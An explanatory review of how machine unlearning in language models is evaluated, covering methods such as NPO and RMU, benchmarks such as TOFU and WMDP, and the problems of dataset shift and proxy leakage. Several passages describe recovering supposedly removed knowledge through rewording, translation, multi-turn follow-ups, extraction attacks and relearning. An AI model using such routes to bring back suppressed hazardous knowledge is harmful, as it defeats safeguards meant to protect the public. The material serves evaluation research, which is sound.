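# Threats to validity in machine unlearning: dataset shift and proxy leakage in evaluation

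## What an unlearning claim says and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Most current work concerns large language models, whose training text is so vast that developers seldom know where a given fact came from. Evaluators usually test whether unlearning worked by asking the model a fixed list of questions and scoring its answers. The score supports the claim that unlearning worked only if those questions resemble what users will ask later, and only if the answers depend on the target knowledge rather than on some cue in the question.

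Privacy law is one reason to want unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", and other jurisdictions also have deletion rights. Copyright is another reason. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, points to the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) adds material that is illegal to possess, such as the child sexual abuse images found in the training data of image generators like Stable Diffusion. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, even without a deletion request, so that a model does not help someone build a bioweapon or mount a cyberattack, whichever documents it learned from.

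### Deletion and suppression

Suppose a company could afford to remove the forget set from its training data and retrain the model from scratch. The retrained model is the reference for correct behaviour because the forget set cannot have influenced it. It may still answer questions about a person whose records were removed, either with a made-up answer or with one that is partly right because of other training data.

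Exact unlearning means matching this reference completely. Because training is partly random, the same data can produce many slightly different models, so the definition compares distributions. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) say a method unlearns exactly if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the forget set. Brimhall and colleagues know of no exact method for neural networks that avoids retraining altogether. The common approach saves checkpoints during training, returns to one that the forget set had not yet influenced, and resumes from there without the unwanted data. If an unwanted example was in the first batch, this can take as much computation as starting over.

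Approximate unlearning relaxes the match: the two distributions only have to lie within a stated distance of each other. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any single record. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ the retrained one. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes, the definition requires

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

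and the same with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both close to zero, an observer can hardly tell which of the two models is in front of them. Most practical methods aim in this direction without proving that they arrive. Brimhall and colleagues tried four published methods on image classifiers and could distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones in every case.

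Suppression has a different aim. A developer who wants a model to stop discussing pathogens is setting a policy about outputs, which doesn't correspond to any particular subset of the training data. Yoon and colleagues show why the difference matters using the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning traces that its developer had no right to use. A filter that blocks the questions in that dataset would pass a test made of those same questions, even though the model could still have the skill the traces taught. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion, judged against a retrained model. Usage has not followed them so far. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a methods paper from November, still counts the suppression of hazardous knowledge as unlearning. The choice of word probably matters less than the evidence each claim needs. A suppression claim doesn't need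 the comparison with a retrained model that a deletion claim does, but it has to hold for whatever users type.

For large models, the retrained model is usually unavailable. Training costs too much to repeat for every request, and outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. When the target is a whole topic, there may be no identifiable set of documents to leave out. Qiu and colleagues instead use a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Benchmark designers get around the problem by teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that is cheap enough to repeat with some of the facts left out.

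Even a sound claim about a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) does not extend to a product built around the model. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed personal details in an AI agent's prompt or document store, where editing the weights could not remove them. The agent leaked those details on 22–86% of queries.

### How the methods change a model

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, making the correct answers there less probable. The updates can also damage the model's general ability to write, so a common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

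Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but it compares each probability with the original model's and gives an example less weight the further its probability has fallen. Training can again include the retain set to help preserve the knowledge the model should keep.

Refusal training teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with some form of "I don't know", alongside ordinary training on the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a hundred phrasings of the refusal and called the method preference optimisation. Some later papers label it DPO, after the technique that inspired it.

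*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection (RMU). RMU changes a model's weights so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, move towards one fixed random vector on forget data. On retain data, the activations stay close to those of the original model. Xu and colleagues observe that what RMU protects therefore depends on what the retain data cover.

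Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, RMU as scrambling internal representations, and refusal training as changing when the model abstains. None of the four methods guarantees a match with the retrained model, so each run has to be tested to see whether it comes close.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical evaluation into a base model, the data for unlearning, the test questions and the metrics. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has all four and is a good worked example.

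Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on facts about 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 invented the authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, giving 4,000 pairs that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The final version fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because a first attempt that left them to GPT-4 produced authors mostly born in the 1970s and book titles full of "whispers" and "shadows". Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

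The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the other authors form the retain set. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained model. The unlearning step then runs one of the methods above for five passes over the forget set.

The forget prompts in the test are the same questions the model saw in fine-tuning. The retain prompts cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts, so a tester can see how far any damage extends to other knowledge.

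For the forget prompts the central measure is the truth ratio. Take the question of which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The original answer was a full sentence naming historical fiction. Because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of that exact sentence, the measure uses a paraphrase, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and compares it with five false answers in the same form, such as one that names romance. With $q$ for the question, $\tilde a$ for the paraphrased correct answer and $\hat a$ for a false one,

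$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over the false answers of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of the answers. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model gives the true answer 0.60 and the false ones 0.12 on average, so the ratio is 0.2. A retrained model, whose training data never mentioned Montenegro, might give 0.30 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.9. Now suppose unlearning lowers the true answer to 0.05 and the false ones to 0.01. The model would no longer produce the true answer, and a tester who looked only at its output would conclude that the fact was forgotten. But the ratio is still 0.2, because the value for the true answer is still five times the average for the false ones.

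A single ratio is weak evidence, so TOFU collects the ratios for all forget prompts and compares the unlearned model's distribution with the retrained model's. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, where each curve gives the share of prompts at or below a given ratio. The test's p-value is the forget quality. If it is above 0.05, the test detects no difference between the two models and the method passes. As a check, Maini and colleagues compared the fully fine-tuned Llama model with the retrained one on the 10% forget set and got a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Comparing two models that had never been trained on the forget data gave 0.87.

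A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same imperfect method can pass on a small set of questions and fail on a larger one. Under the formula in the TOFU paper, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes on the 1% forget set, which has 40 questions, but any gap over about 0.10 fails on the 10% set, which has 400. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that every method it compared scored worse on the 5% set than on the 1% set, and attributes the scale of the score to the test's statistical power.

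A model that produces gibberish can also pass, because it gives true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then look like those of the retrained model. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retain prompts, which is near zero if any one score is. None of the four original baselines, which include gradient ascent and refusal training, reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% set. On the larger sets, some scored well on forgetting, but those models had become unusable.

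TOFU's truth ratio uses reworded answers but keeps the original questions, so it can show that a fact survives in another phrasing of the answer but not that rephrasing the question would bring the fact back. Maini and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that unlearning changes a model only around a particular query. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changed considerably depending on whether the original or the paraphrased answer served as the reference.

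### The other benchmarks

Much of the evidence about unlearning in language models comes from four more benchmarks. They differ from TOFU mainly in where the target knowledge comes from, and therefore in whether a retrained model can exist.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Source of that knowledge | Forget prompts | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter (2023) | The Harry Potter books | Original training | 300 prompts about the books | No |
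| TOFU (2024) | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Fine-tuning | The fine-tuning questions | Yes |
| WMDP (2024) | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Original training | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | No |
| RWKU (2024) | 200 famous people | Original training | Gap-filling, questions, adversarial prompts | No |
| MUSE (2024) | BBC news articles or Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Passages to continue, questions | Yes |

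Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich introduced Who's Harry Potter. GPT-4 grades the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 5, and general tests of common sense and science check that the model keeps its other abilities. The target is realistic but hard to define, because fan sites and blogs retell the same plots, and it is unclear whether a model that has forgotten the novels should have forgotten those retellings too.

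WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses separate data for unlearning and testing. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the biology part: the forget data are the research papers from which experts wrote the questions, and the retain data are general biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude anything close to the questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A successful method lowers accuracy on these questions towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while leaving accuracy unchanged on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. RMU largely manages this on the model Zephyr-7B, but Thaker and colleagues note that it also leaves the model near chance on MMLU's virology questions, which test knowledge it was supposed to keep. WMDP measures suppression because it does not compare the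 unlearned model with a retrained one.

RWKU, short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, supplies only the name of each person and leaves developers to generate their own forget data. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains that RWKU uses famous people because an ordinary pretrained model almost certainly knows the facts about them already. The 13,131 test questions include some designed to draw out the knowledge the model was meant to forget. RWKU also tests whether the model keeps neighbouring facts, and its baseline methods failed to do well at forgetting the target facts and keeping the neighbouring ones at the same time.

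MUSE, the Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, tests verbatim recall, factual knowledge, privacy leakage, general utility, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated requests. For factual knowledge, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes 100 questions about the forget set and 100 about retain texts not used in the unlearning, all scored by overlap with the reference answer. The privacy measure tests whether an attacker could tell that a text was in the training data, and compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The two memorisation scores, for verbatim recall and factual knowledge of the forget set, include no such comparison and treat lower as better, so a model that refuses every question would score better than the retrained model, which would occasionally get an answer partly right.

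TOFU's design includes a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that ran TOFU without that comparison and judged forgetting by whether the unlearned model failed to reproduce the answer. A TOFU result can therefore support a claim about deletion in one paper but only a claim about suppression in another.

### Which tests the field relies on

Thaker and colleagues examined the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public reading list on GitHub. Of these, 82% used the evaluation structure described above, with separate sets of forget and retain prompts. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a curated list can be unrepresentative, but the ranking of benchmarks is broadly similar in a wider survey by Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers. Their benchmark table lists 31 studies that used TOFU, 17 that used WMDP,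 10 for MUSE, 9 for Who's Harry Potter and 3 for RWKU.

All five benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024 and were designed around models that are now small and old, but they remain the standard. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on TOFU, built the shared toolkit *OpenUnlearning* around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used. In September 2026 Yu and colleagues wrote that the same three dominate current evaluation, and method papers from November 2026 still report results on them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, names the same five benchmarks as the table above, and Xu and colleagues include all five among fifteen representative ones. Several of the newer entries target known gaps, such as facts that forget and retain documents share, or the form of a test question.

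Researchers have agreed on benchmarks but still disagree on how to score unlearning methods. According to Xu and colleagues' account of the toolkit's matched comparison on TOFU, a simplified form of NPO beats RMU when the ranking combines memorisation, privacy and utility, even though RMU suppresses the target more strongly. Gradient difference also suppresses the target strongly, but it departs from the retrained model's behaviour, which lowers its privacy score. When the ranking excludes privacy, gradient difference comes out ahead.

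## Dataset shift and proxy leakage defined

All of those rankings are based on answers to a fixed list of prompts. The rankings can be misleading if the prompts differ from the ones users type (dataset shift) or if a cue in a prompt, rather than the target knowledge, determines the score (proxy leakage).

### From a fact to a user's question

A developer chooses knowledge to remove, picks a forget set to represent it, writes test prompts to check the result, and then releases the model to users who write their own prompts. Each step can introduce a mismatch with the one before.

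The forget set may not match the knowledge the developer wants to remove. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. The model may retain anything the developer leaves out. Facts also imply other facts, so it is unclear whether a model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

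The test prompts sample the forget set thinly, often with one question per fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a dataset that asks for each fact in several ways. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question supplies the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986". A test made of direct questions can't show whether the model can still answer the other two kinds. Peleg and colleagues call unlearning an asymmetric problem because the model has to forget a few facts however it is asked about them, while retaining everything else it knows.

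Users also question the model in ways that no tester planned, such as asking in another language, continuing an earlier conversation, or putting the question inside a longer request. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, recommend designing evaluations around the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing, and reporting leakage separately for each format.

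### Leakage as a weighted sum

Let $P$ be a distribution of prompts that bear on the target knowledge. The leakage of a model $M$ under $P$ is the expected rate at which its responses reveal the target:

$$L_P(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\Pr(M\text{'s response to } x \text{ reveals the target})\big]$$

$P$ excludes prompts unrelated to the target. These make up most of what users type, and including them would make almost any model look safe.

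Because $P$ is part of the definition, a model's leakage rate depends on the choice of $P$. The comparison with a retrained model also depends on the prompts. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance between the two models to be measured on their outputs, but only after a prompt distribution and a decoding rule (the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities) have been fixed. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of keeping the chance of revealing the target below a small tolerance for every prompt. This is stricter than requiring a low average, which a model can achieve even if a rare kind of prompt leaks badly.

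Sorting the prompts into types shows where the leaks come from. If $w_t$ is the share of prompts of type $t$ and $\ell_t(M)$ is the leak rate on that type, then

$$L_P(M) = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t(M), \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

Here is an invented example. A developer tests an unlearned model on direct questions, finds 2% leakage and releases it. Users then ask about the target in four ways:

| Prompt type | Share of use | Leak rate | Contribution to the total |
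|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Reworded question | 35% | 10% | 3.5 points |
| Another format | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Mixed prompt | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| All prompts | 100% | | 10.8% |

Leakage in use is more than five times the level measured in the test, although nobody changed the model between the test and the release. Prompts in another format make up 15% of use but cause about 42% of the leaks.

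This kind of dataset shift is called covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. *JAWS* (2022), a paper on measuring predictive uncertainty, calls this a strong but common assumption. In the example, it means the testers' reworded questions leak as often as the users' do. The assumption would fail if the testers changed only a word or two while users rephrased the whole question.

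If the assumption holds, the usual correction is to weight each type's results by its share of use. If the developer had tested all four types in equal numbers, the raw average would have been 15.5%, and reweighting would have corrected it to 10.8%.

Reweighting can't repair a type that the developer never tested, because there is no leak rate to multiply by the weight. The same limit applies to training a predictor on one distribution for use on another. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the condition for that case as

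$$P_{\text{test}}(x) > 0 \implies P_{\text{train}}(x) > 0$$

where "test" means the setting in which the predictor will be used. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) likewise limits ordinary reweighting to cases where the sampled data cover everything in the target distribution. For unlearning, any prompt that could turn up in use needs some chance of turning up in the test.

Suppose the developer had tested every prompt type except mixed prompts. The tested types contribute 8.8 percentage points to the overall leak rate. Mixed prompts could leak anywhere from never to always, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.8% to 18.8%. Rescaling the tested types to cover all prompts gives 9.8%, but this assumes that mixed prompts leak at the average rate of the rest. If the developer had tested only direct questions, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%.

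Having only a few prompts of a given type may not help much either. If mixed prompts make up 10% of use but only two of the 400 test prompts, each of those two carries 5% of the total weight, so one extra leak changes the estimate by five percentage points.

### What the retrained model would have said

For a deletion claim, the leak rate alone is not enough, because the retrained model sometimes gives the target answer too. Excess leakage subtracts its rate. With $U$ for the unlearned model and $R$ for the retrained one,

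$$E_P(U) = \sum_t w_t\,\big(\ell_t(U) - \ell_t(R)\big)$$

The correction can be large. Kim and colleagues tested models on TOFU's original questions and on indirect versions, written by GPT-4o, that left out the author's name. GPT-4o also judged whether each response revealed the target. The retrained model, which had never seen the forget set, leaked on 23.75% of the original questions and 3.60% of the indirect ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the invented authors are similar enough for the model to infer some of the answers.

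On the same questions, a model unlearned with RMU had leak rates of 4.00% on direct questions and 14.55% on indirect ones, so its excess leakage was −19.75 and +10.95 points. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall excess of −4.4 points, which hides an indirect leak rate four times that of the retrained model. A deletion claim needs an excess near zero for each type of prompt. A large negative excess also counts against the claim, because it means the model gives certain answers less often than it would have if trained without the forget set. A suppression claim can use the raw leak rate, where lower is better.

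Decoding can change leak rates even if the prompts stay the same. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, while deployed systems usually sample from the probabilities. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the expected score of the most revealing response among $k$ samples. One question, from the news part of MUSE, asks for the new number of a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model unlearned with NPO gave an irrelevant answer under greedy decoding, but the correct number, 669, appeared among 64 samples. It also appeared among 64 samples from the retrained model, so for this question, at least, a leak after many attempts is poor evidence of residual knowledge.

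An evaluator also can't tell from an average leak rate what repeated attempts would reveal. If every prompt has a 2% chance of leaking, independently on each attempt, 64 attempts at a prompt reveal the target at least once about 73% of the time. If 2% of prompts always leak and the rest never do, repeating a prompt makes no difference.

### The same sum for retained ability

To measure what a model has kept, an evaluator can replace the leak rate with the share of correct answers on prompts about retained knowledge, weighting each prompt type by how often users ask it. The evaluator then compares this score with the retrained model's for a deletion claim, or with the original model's for a suppression claim. Retain prompts chosen for convenience can hide damage, just as direct forget prompts can hide leaks.

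Peleg and colleagues used RMU to make a small Llama model forget the Challenger disaster, with training data adapted from an older benchmark. General-knowledge accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but accuracy on questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero. The practical effect of this loss depends on how many users ask about the shuttle.

Question format also affects how much ability a model appears to keep after unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that NPO preserves about as much ability as methods like RMU on multiple-choice questions, but much less when the model has to write its own answer. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, adds that benchmarks often use their own criteria for usefulness, which may not match what people need from a model.

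### When a cue decides the score

Proxy leakage is present when a test score depends on a cue in the prompt as well as on the target knowledge. Let $S(k,c)$ be the expected share of correct answers on the forget prompts, with $k=1$ if the model has the knowledge and $k=0$ if it doesn't, and with $c=1$ if the cue is present and $c=0$ if it is absent. In a clean test, adding the cue makes no difference:

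$$S(k,1) = S(k,0) \quad \text{for } k = 0 \text{ and } k = 1$$

A cue can break this equality by triggering suppression, so that $S(1,1) < S(1,0)$. The model still has the knowledge but doesn't output it when the cue appears, which makes unlearning look better than it is. Thaker and colleagues showed that a simple filter for the names of forgotten authors can do this on TOFU. Changes to a model's weights can have a similar effect. Peleg and colleagues asked their unlearned models which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", a question unrelated to the shuttle disaster. The original model correctly answered L, but the RMU model produced the word "Answer" repeatedly. In the data used for unlearning, "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set, so the name alone was apparently enough to disrupt the response.

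The size of the error depends on how common the cue is. A model might know 90% of the target facts but refuse whenever a prompt contains the author's full name. If 95% of the test prompts contain it, the model answers 4.5% of them correctly and seems to have forgotten nearly everything. If only half of users' prompts contain it, the model answers 45% of those correctly. Proxy leakage misleads here because the cue is rarer in use than in the test. If every user typed the full name, the suppression claim would be correct, although the model would still have deleted nothing.

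A cue can also supply the answer, so that $S(0,1) > S(0,0)$. The model then scores well without the knowledge, and unlearning looks less effective than it is. Multiple-choice options are an obvious risk, because the right one may stand out. If the options give away the answer to 40% of the questions in a four-option test, a model that knows nothing and guesses the rest would score 55%. An evaluator expecting 25% could mistake the difference for residual knowledge. Both kinds of cue can occur in the same test, and their effects can partly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't rule out either kind.

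The phrase "proxy leakage" has no settled definition. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (2026) uses "single-proxy leakage" for an unrelated problem, in which the bias of a stand-in model distorts an explanation of what a user prefers. Papers on unlearning more often speak of spurious features or shortcuts, and they use these words for several different faults:

- Thaker and colleagues use "spurious feature" for wording in a test that told a classifier which set a question came from. This is proxy leakage in the sense defined above.
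- Feng and colleagues use "spurious correlations" for patterns that the forget and retain data share. When they trained Phi-1.5 on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about the others.
- In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), "spurious unlearning" means that a response gets a low score because it rewords the secret, even though it still reveals it. That is a fault of the metric.
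- *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applies "shortcut" to the model itself, when it learns to hide knowledge that it still has.

In machine learning, "leakage" also has an older meaning, data leakage, which is a spurious relationship in the data that is absent from the population a claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 affected papers across 17 fields. Data leakage usually makes a model look too good, because a high score counts as success. In an unlearning test, a low score on the forget prompts counts as success, so a cue that raises the score makes the method look worse.

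### Behavioural forgetting and inaccessible information

An average over prompts suits a claim about typical use, but privacy may require more, since one person who finds the right wording can expose a secret. For this reason, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, separate two goals. Behavioural forgetting means that the model appears to have forgotten under one specified test distribution. Information inaccessibility means that nobody can recover the information through any of a specified family of what they call access paths, which include paraphrases, translations, encoded questions and deliberate attacks.

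In the invented example above, the 10.8% average would therefore be the wrong figure for a privacy claim. The 30% leak rate on prompts in another format would matter more, because someone looking for the secret could use that format every time. Lizzo and Heck accept that no experiment can certify inaccessibility. Testing more access paths only strengthens the evidence for it.

They propose three levels of testing, each harder to pass than the last. In-distribution forgetting uses the benchmark's original examples and is the current default. Access-path generalisation changes the form of a question but keeps its meaning, for instance by rewording or translating it. Adversarial recoverability allows purpose-built prompts, extraction attacks and relearning, in which an attacker trains the model a little further to recover the knowledge.

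Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a fixed test supports only a claim of success on that benchmark, though a developer could argue that this is good enough in practice because testing at all three levels takes a lot of work. A single access path on which forgetting fails is enough to show that the result is no privacy guarantee, and they found that a model that passed TOFU's forgetting test in English failed it in Hindi script. This refutes a claimed guarantee, but it doesn't measure how much the model would leak in ordinary use. TOFU's test is also sensitive to any difference from the retrained model, including too much suppression, so the failure in Hindi doesn't by itself prove that users could recover the facts.

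### Ordinary questions from real users

Thaker and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker. They point out that most unlearning papers never state a threat model, meaning who might try to get the information and how. Their own is the weakest they consider reasonable, in which people ask coherent questions on the benchmark's topic and in its original language. It excludes prompts found by an optimisation program, access to the model's weights, and nonsense strings. It also excludes translation, so the Hindi test would fall outside it. Even within these limits, they found simple questions that brought back supposedly unlearned information or worsened answers about retained knowledge.

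Thaker and colleagues agree that all tests of language models are brittle, since scores on any benchmark shift when someone rewords the questions. They argue that this brittleness only makes the leaderboard noisy on an ordinary benchmark, but can mean a privacy violation after unlearning. They also found that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to harmless changes than it was before, which general brittleness wouldn't explain.

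Even this modest threat model is a proxy for real users. No published study appears to run unlearned models on logged user prompts, although researchers have released large collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The deployment weights $w_t$ are therefore unmeasured. In the invented example, an evaluator who knew all four leak rates but none of the weights could conclude only that leakage lies between 2% and 30%.

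The closest work studies how people use chatbots but does not take its prompts from logs. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) studies ordinary conversations, including a controlled two-round test in which the model can correct itself. Knowledge that seemed to be gone after a single question could reappear through feedback or earlier context. Such follow-ups are probably common in practice, because a user who gets a refusal or a strange answer is likely to rephrase the question. The unlearning method may therefore affect the mix of prompts a model receives.

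Logs from an unlearned product may also be hard to find. In 2025, *SoK* found no commercial product that offered unlearning or claimed to use it. Logs from ordinary chatbots would help with popular targets such as Harry Potter, but much less with a private individual. If one prompt in 100,000 concerned that person, a million logged prompts would contain about ten relevant ones, too few to estimate the shares of four prompt types reliably. Evaluators can still publish a separate leak rate for each type, so a developer with better data on its own users can weight the rates by how common each type is.

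## How the choice of forget set limits the claim

Even perfect data on users' questions wouldn't help a developer whose forget set was wrong. Someone might ask a developer to "forget this novel", but an unlearning method needs examples, so somebody has to turn the request into a list of texts. That list can leave out much of what the person meant, include facts the model should keep, or consist of material unlike what people ask companies to remove.

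### Text that the forget set helps to predict

A developer who unlearns a novel will probably leave its fan fiction out of the forget set, even though fan fiction retells and extends the novel. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them. They then used NPO to unlearn one novel, with the other 11 as the retain set. They scored the fan-fiction sentences with Min-K% Prob, which uses the probabilities of a text's least likely words to estimate whether the text was in the training data. They also measured how far these sentences were from the novel's sentences by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside the model. Sentences further from the novel tended to look less forgotten.

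This pilot is flawed because the fan fiction was itself in the fine-tuning data. The forget set did not include it, so a membership test that flagged it was at least partly right.

The main experiment generates new sentences instead. They form a surrogate set, which the model can learn from the forget set but which lies far from it in embedding space. The procedure works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone. If a sentence becomes more probable in the copy, the forget set helps to predict it.
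2. Compute an embedding for every sentence in the forget set, by averaging the original model's last-layer activations over the sentence.
3. Take a sentence from the forget set and let the original model continue it. The continuation is the first draft.
4. Search for changes to the draft that move its embedding away from a random batch of forget-set embeddings. The search adapts a jailbreaking technique, but doesn't aim at any particular output.
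5. Have the model rephrase the result as normal prose, choosing each word from a weighted mixture of the two models' probabilities, $w_f P_f + w_0 P_0$. Here $P_f$ belongs to the fine-tuned copy, $P_0$ to the original model, and $w_f > w_0$, which favours wording that the forget set made more likely. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times.
6. Discard any sentence that fails one of three filters. Fine-tuning must have raised its probability by more than it did for the bottom quarter of the forget set. Its average distance to the 100 nearest forget-set sentences must be at least 1.5 times the usual distance within the forget set. And the original model must find it about as probable as normal forget-set text, which removes gibberish.

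A hundred such sentences are enough for the test. To check that they still concerned Book X, Jia and colleagues clustered them by topic together with sentences from all the novels. About 90% fell into clusters dominated by Book X.

The full experiment applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) with three forget sets (Book X, toxic online comments, and the biology texts from WMDP), giving 18 unlearned models. The paper describes seven families of metric but sets aside two as impractical (comparison with a retrained model and accuracy on question-and-answer tests). The experiments still used seven metrics because membership tests, one of the five remaining families, supplied three.

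For each metric, Jia and colleagues computed a standardised difference between the two sets:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on the surrogate set} - \text{mean on the forget set}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

A combination of model, forget set, method and metric counted as a disagreement when $d$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which happened in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). In 68 of the 77, the surrogate set looked less forgotten than the forget set, and in the other nine it looked more forgotten. The rate varied a lot with the forget set. Disagreements occurred in 38 of 42 cases for the novel, 22 of 42 for the biology texts and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments.

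The procedure looks for sentences on which the metrics will probably disagree, so the 61.1% doesn't measure the share of ordinary related text that escapes unlearning. When Jia and colleagues lowered the distance requirement from 1.5 to 1, most of the differences on Llama-3 fell below one standard deviation and some were close to zero. They present the method as a search for counterexamples, and it does show that a good score on the forget set can coexist with a much worse one on text learned from it. It doesn't show how much of Book X the model retains. The scores come only from unlearned models, and a model never trained on Book X might also assign high probability to many of the surrogate sentences, since a language model wrote them.

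### Claims about data and claims about knowledge

Jia and colleagues argue that language models generalise, so a text's influence reaches beyond its exact sentences. They therefore reject the defence a developer could offer that the request was to remove Book X and the surrogate sentences were never on the list. But they accept that a surrogate set is unnecessary when the goal is to remove exact records, such as personal information. They aren't entirely consistent about privacy, since they also cite compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation as a case where derived knowledge should be removed.

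A claim about data is that the influence of certain documents has been removed from the model. A claim about knowledge is that the model can no longer express certain facts or skills, wherever it learned them. Suppose a company retrains a model without the Harry Potter novels but keeps the fan sites. The new model satisfies the claim about data exactly, because it was never trained on the novels, but it fails the claim about knowledge because it can still name Harry's school.

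So the developer is right that a claim about data doesn't require a low score on the surrogate set, but it does require more than a check of the listed sentences. If the model could have learned something only from Book X, a model retrained without the book wouldn't reproduce it in any wording. The unlearned model should then match the retrained one on surrogate sentences as well as on the novel's own. The experiment above can't test this because it has no retrained model.

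When a claim is about removing knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of the target, so the surrogate test is fair. Jia and colleagues call the forget set in this case a partial proxy for what people want removed, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the training data. Published definitions often don't specify whether the target is data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, for instance, lists sets of images, news articles and practical know-how together as things a developer might unlearn.

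### From a song to a forget set

A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song doesn't know which documents in a trillion-word training corpus the model learned the lyrics from, and the company that trained it may not know either. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call the step of identifying those documents forget set curation. They built a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, from 4,616 songs in the Billboard charts and 50 books.

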